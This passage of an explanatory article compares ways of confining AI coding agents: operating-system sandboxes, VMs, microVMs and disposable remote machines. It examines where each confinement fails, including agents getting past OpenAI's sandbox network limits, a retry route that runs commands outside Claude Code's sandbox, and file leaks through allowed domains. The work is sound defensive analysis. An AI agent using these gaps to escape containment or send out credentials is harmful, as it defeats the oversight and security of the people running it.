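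| Credentials | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Limits on destructive actions | None | 2 | 2 |
| Logs | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The rule against sharing a kernel applies only to the top row. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement combines a strong VM with an open network and exposed credentials, which gives "a false sense of security".

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the head of the software vendor Coder, counts a set-up as protected against data theft if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. E2B fails because its users' secrets are in environment variables that the agent can read, while the combination with Warden passes.

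A pass may not mean much, however. The same article gives the network limits in OpenAI's July sandbox a probable 2, and agents got through them. Combining products by taking the higher score can also mislead. Another of georgebuilds' examples combines two tools for developers' own computers and scores 3 in most layers because the kernel enforces the limits. One flaw in that kernel could defeat all of those layers, which the combined score doesn't show.

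The score of 4 for microVMs is also doubtful. PwnEscape worked because the host kernel still processes packets from its guests, so part of what an attacker needs is still present. According to TechRadar's article, most of the scores come from product documentation rather than tests, and no layer covers what happens after a sandbox fails, such as how quickly staff can shut it down or replace stolen credentials. For now, the system is more useful as a list of questions to ask a vendor than as a ranking.

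### How many organisations comply?

The best available count covers the documented features of products, not what organisations do in practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 and found documented sandboxing or VM isolation for nine. Of the 13 agents aimed at businesses, seven came with options for limiting the agent's behaviour but had no documented sandboxing or containment.

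The true share of products that follow the rule could be higher than nine in 30, because Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products and a company may isolate its agents without saying so publicly. The share could also be lower, because their category includes any sandboxing, so a product could qualify while its code shares a kernel with valuable systems. Some of the 30 may not run generated code at all. The count also predates the July incident, and companies may have changed their practice since then.

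## Does the rule apply to a developer's own computer?

A company can move an agent's scripts off a server because the server doesn't usually need them. A coding agent is harder to move off a developer's laptop because it needs much of what makes the laptop valuable. Suppose the analyst's colleague maintains the sales application. Her laptop holds its source code, a key to the company's cloud account, a key for pushing code to the shared repository, a browser logged in to her email, and a folder of another team's work. She wants the agent to fix a bug, run the tests and push the result. The agent needs the source code and at least one key to do this, but if she runs it on the laptop as it is, AI-generated code shares a kernel with everything there.

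A developer can approve each of the agent's commands herself, let her laptop's operating system confine them, run the agent in a VM on the laptop, or run it on a disposable remote machine.

### Approving each command

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic thought this could work because most users were developers who could judge a command, but users developed approval fatigue within weeks.

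The approval rate of about 93% doesn't by itself show that users were careless, since it could have been exactly right if 93% of the requests were harmless. The decline in attention that Anthropic also found is more worrying. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* adds that users reject only 3% of individual requests, and that 62% of users have either told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts.

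Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a sensible way to supervise a single agent, though an interruption can easily come too late to stop a command from deleting a folder or sending a key.

Prompts can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user agreed to trust its folder. Claude Code now ignores a project's settings until the user agrees.

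An approved command can read, change and send whatever the developer can. Running it on her laptop may satisfy the production version of the rule, because no production service runs there. But it fails the tenant version, which forbids sharing a kernel with credentials. The tenant version is more useful here, because code with a key to production can do as much damage as code with direct access to the server.

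### A sandbox on the laptop's kernel

Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap relies on the same namespaces as containers. Landlock can restrict files in a similar way. In each case, the laptop's own kernel enforces the limits, which also apply to any processes that a command starts.

Anthropic reports that this sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure safety. The safety of commands that no longer need approval now depends on the sandbox's settings, which have gaps.

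By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and it needs approval for each new network domain, but it can read nearly the whole computer. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warned that this included the usual locations of cloud keys and SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), and advised users to block access to them. A stolen key is of little use to a command that can't send it anywhere, so Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says both file and network limits are necessary. It also warns that data can leak if a broad domain such as GitHub is allowed, and most coding agents need GitHub or a similar site.

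The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools follow separate permission rules, so blocking a file in the sandbox doesn't stop them from reading it. Local MCP servers, helper programs that connect an agent to other tools, run with the developer's full access. Anthropic tells users to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a VM or its standalone sandbox if they want everything behind one boundary.

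When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can also ask to retry it outside. The user's permission mode determines who approves the retry, and in the mode that skips prompts, it runs without anyone's approval. If a developer turns off prompts because she trusts the sandbox, the agent can therefore leave the sandbox when a command fails. "Strict sandbox mode" disables the retry. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a separate setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

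On recent versions of Ubuntu, bubblewrap needs permission to create user namespaces, the feature that exposed the OVSwrap flaw. Anthropic recommends giving this permission to bubblewrap alone, which is safer than lifting the restriction for every program.

### What developers get by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and commands on native Windows always run without it. Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans now default to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Without the sandbox, any command the second model approves runs on the laptop's kernel with the developer's permissions.

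Another option, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, removes the reviewer too, though rules that block specific tools still apply. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive sessions start in this mode. That figure may include sessions inside VMs, where skipping prompts is much more reasonable.

OpenAI's Codex has a mode called `workspace-write`, which uses bubblewrap to confine shell commands on Linux, according to OpenClaw. CodeBuddy, another coding agent, has a sandbox that users enable with a command, and its documentation warns that "platform support does not mean the sandbox is enabled". An employer who wants to know whether developers' agents are confined therefore has to check the agents' settings as well as the list of approved products.

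### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic used a full VM for Claude Cowork because Cowork's typical users are office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands. The VM runs on the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. It has its own Linux kernel and can access only Claude's settings folder and the folder the user selects. The user can share the selected folder as read-only or without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain.

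The agent's control loop originally ran inside the VM, so no process outside had the authority to let a command out. Anthropic moved the loop to the host for reliability and says this had minimal effect on security, since the VM still limits which files and connections the code that Claude runs can use. That seems right for the code, but the loop now handles the VM's output on the same kernel that manages the user's other files, so a flaw in the loop would matter more. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some have to work with programs there. Those servers now run outside the VM, and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

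Two problems remained. One was the leak of a user's files through Anthropic's own address, which the network rules allowed. A new proxy accepts requests to that address only if they carry the VM's own session token, so a key planted by an attacker no longer works. The proxy has to run inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs. An agent that took over the guest kernel could presumably interfere with the proxy.

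The other problem was that the VM's isolation, which protects the laptop from the agent, also hid the agent from the company's security team. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each employee's computer for signs of an attack. This software detects Cowork's VM as a single process and can't inspect what runs inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

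Detection software inside the guest would help only until an agent with root access switched it off. A network proxy's records are harder to tamper with, but they don't show what the agent does to files.

### How much of the laptop goes into the VM?

Docker Sandboxes run each agent in a microVM with its own kernel and a private copy of Docker, and the agent has administrator rights inside it. A proxy on the host adds the agent's API keys to outgoing requests, and a new sandbox blocks outbound connections unless a rule allows them. The project folder is the hardest part to isolate, and Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three ways to handle it.

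With a direct mount, the usual choice, the agent edits the developer's real files. Some of those files run on the host later, when she commits a change, builds the project or opens it in an editor. So code from the guest can run on the laptop with her permissions, without any flaw in a kernel or hypervisor. Git's automatic scripts are easy to miss because they don't appear in its normal list of changes. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes letting an agent rewrite hundreds of files for a blog and never opening the folder that contains these scripts.

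In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy and can't change the originals, but it can still read the whole folder, including password files that Git ignores. The third option shares no project folder.

A guide in Fedora Magazine describes a similar setup that uses the container tool Podman with krun, which runs each container in a microVM. Its example mounts the project folder in the microVM, stores Claude's login where the microVM can read it, and doesn't limit network destinations. The agent has its own kernel, but hostile code could still send the project and the login over the network. The guide warns that a microVM isn't "a bulletproof boundary" and recommends a full VM or a cloud VM for software that might be dangerous.

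*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes KVM-Agent, which shares no host folders with the VM. The agent has root in an Ubuntu VM, normally one for each project, and the developer reviews the results before copying them out. Passwords for the developer's main accounts stay on the host. The VM still needs access tokens for the model and the code repository, and it can reach the internet by default, so code running as root could steal the tokens and the source code. Nagashima accepts this risk for research projects whose code isn't especially secret, and points out that deleting the VM doesn't cancel a stolen token. He has used the system for four projects but hasn't yet tested how well the host and network controls hold when an attacker controls the VM.

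### Making a VM easy enough to use

Speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to running an agent in a VM. Docker's article reports that one build took 89 seconds in a sandbox and 105 seconds on the host, and attributes the difference to chance. Nagashima cites a study in which a VM compiled the Linux kernel at 95.9% of the speed of bare hardware.

A survey in *SideKernel* gives a better idea of the obstacles. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one. Among the 33 who had used one, eight complained about setting everything up from scratch, eight about networking, and seven about sharing files. Only four mentioned slowness. Of the 35 who had never tried a sandbox, 21 had never considered it.

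The sample was small and a third of the agent users worked in security, so the real share of sandbox users is probably well below 38%.

SideKernel is a microVM for Macs that its developer designed around these complaints. It mounts the current folder automatically, copies the user's Claude settings into the guest, and keeps the Claude login in a proxy on the host. The user can run a single command to block outside connections except to Anthropic's address, which Claude needs. Cowork leaked files through that address, and none of the reported tests checks for the same leak.

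The developer compared SideKernel with other local microVMs on 23 feature tests, such as whether an image can be pasted into a session. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three others passed 12. The developer ran the tests alone and acknowledges the risk of bias. The scores don't measure security, and SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review. The comparison is still relevant to the rule because a strong boundary doesn't protect developers who find it too annoying to use.

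### One folder, with and without a cloud key

Suppose the developer mounts her project folder in a VM that can reach the code repository and the cloud provider. The folder contains no passwords. Her cloud key can read and delete the company's stored sales data. The agent installs a package that turns out to be malicious.

| What the hostile code can do | Key stays on the host, unused | Key copied into the VM | Proxy on the host adds the key |
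|---|---|---|---|
| Read and change the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read her email session or the other team's folder | No | No | No |
| Steal the cloud key | No | Yes | No |
| Delete the stored sales data | No | Yes | Only if the proxy permits it |
| Run on the laptop later, through a changed project file | If she runs the file unchecked | If she runs the file unchecked | If she runs the file unchecked |

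The guest kernel and hypervisor work perfectly in all three columns. They protect the email session and the other folder because she left those outside the virtual machine, but they can't protect the sales data once she puts the key inside it.

The last column can be misleading. If the developer's laptop runs an SSH agent, a program that holds her login keys, Docker Sandboxes connect to it by default. The keys never enter the VM, but any process inside can request a login through the agent. This setup technically satisfies the tenant version of the rule, but it lets hostile code do much of what it could do with the keys themselves. She would be safer with a key that works only for this repository and a cloud login that can reach only test data.

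### A disposable machine elsewhere

The developer could also send the job to a remote machine with a copy of the repository, then delete the machine afterwards. Claude Code on the web works roughly like this. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox holds only a limited credential for Git. A proxy outside the sandbox checks what the agent is trying to do before adding the real login. For example, it checks that the agent is pushing to the right branch.

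The laptop's other files and logins are then on different hardware from the agent, so for the laptop, the arrangement meets even the hardware version of the rule. The remote machine's operator decides whether it shares hardware with other customers' work. The agent loses access to anything that exists only on the laptop, such as a local database or a Mac application she needs to test.

| Arrangement | What the agent's code can read | What it can change | Where it can send data | Versions of the rule it meets |
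|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each command | Everything the developer can | Everything the developer can | Anywhere | Production, if no production service runs on the laptop |
| Operating-system sandbox | Nearly everything, unless she blocks it | The project folder | Approved domains | Production, on the same condition |
| VM on the laptop | The shared folder and anything she adds | The shared folder, unless it is read-only | Depends on the product and its settings | Tenant, if no credentials are inside |
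| Remote machine | The copied repository and anything she adds | The copy, and whatever its login permits | Depends on its network rules | Hardware, for what stays on the laptop |

The second row describes shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox. None of the four stops the agent from sending what it reads to the company that runs the model. Anthropic points out that prompts and files go to the model provider with or without a sandbox.

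### The case for sharing a kernel here

A developer who is the only user of her laptop has no other tenants to protect. Most of the laptop's valuable contents belong to her account, so hostile code running under that account can take them without attacking the kernel. A sandbox that blocks access to her keys and limits the network guards against these easier attacks, needs little setup, and can run the Mac programs that a Linux VM can't. So Anthropic's acceptance of a shared kernel is reasonable for a developer working alone on code she mostly trusts.

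Some invented numbers show what it depends on. Suppose hostile code runs on one in ten developers' laptops each year, and without a sandbox it always steals something important. Now suppose the developers use a sandbox, but one hostile command in ten still runs outside it, through a retry or a tool that the sandbox doesn't cover. The yearly risk from that route is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If one attacker in 20 brings a working kernel exploit, and laptops are exposed to it 21% of the time, as in the earlier example for Linux hosts, the risk from the kernel is:

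0.10 × 0.05 × 0.21 ≈ 0.1%

In this example, stricter settings would reduce risk about ten times as much as a separate kernel would. But if AI makes kernel exploits so cheap that every attacker uses one, the kernel risk rises to 2.1% and becomes the larger risk. Running the whole agent in a VM would reduce both risks, as long as the developer doesn't copy her keys into it.

Sharing a kernel is therefore justifiable only if the developer's sandbox is on, with strict mode enabled and her key files blocked. She also has to install updates promptly and keep the list of allowed network domains short. A company can set most of this for all its developers through managed settings, which is safer than relying on each of them to remember.

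The answer also depends on what the laptop can reach. If the developer has a key that can change production or read customers' data, an attack on her laptop affects many other people, so she is no longer risking only her own work. Her employer should keep that key off any kernel that runs the agent's code, or replace it with one that can do less damage. The same caution makes sense when she asks the agent to try out a stranger's repository, even if her keys are harmless, because hostile code is much more likely to run than in her everyday work.
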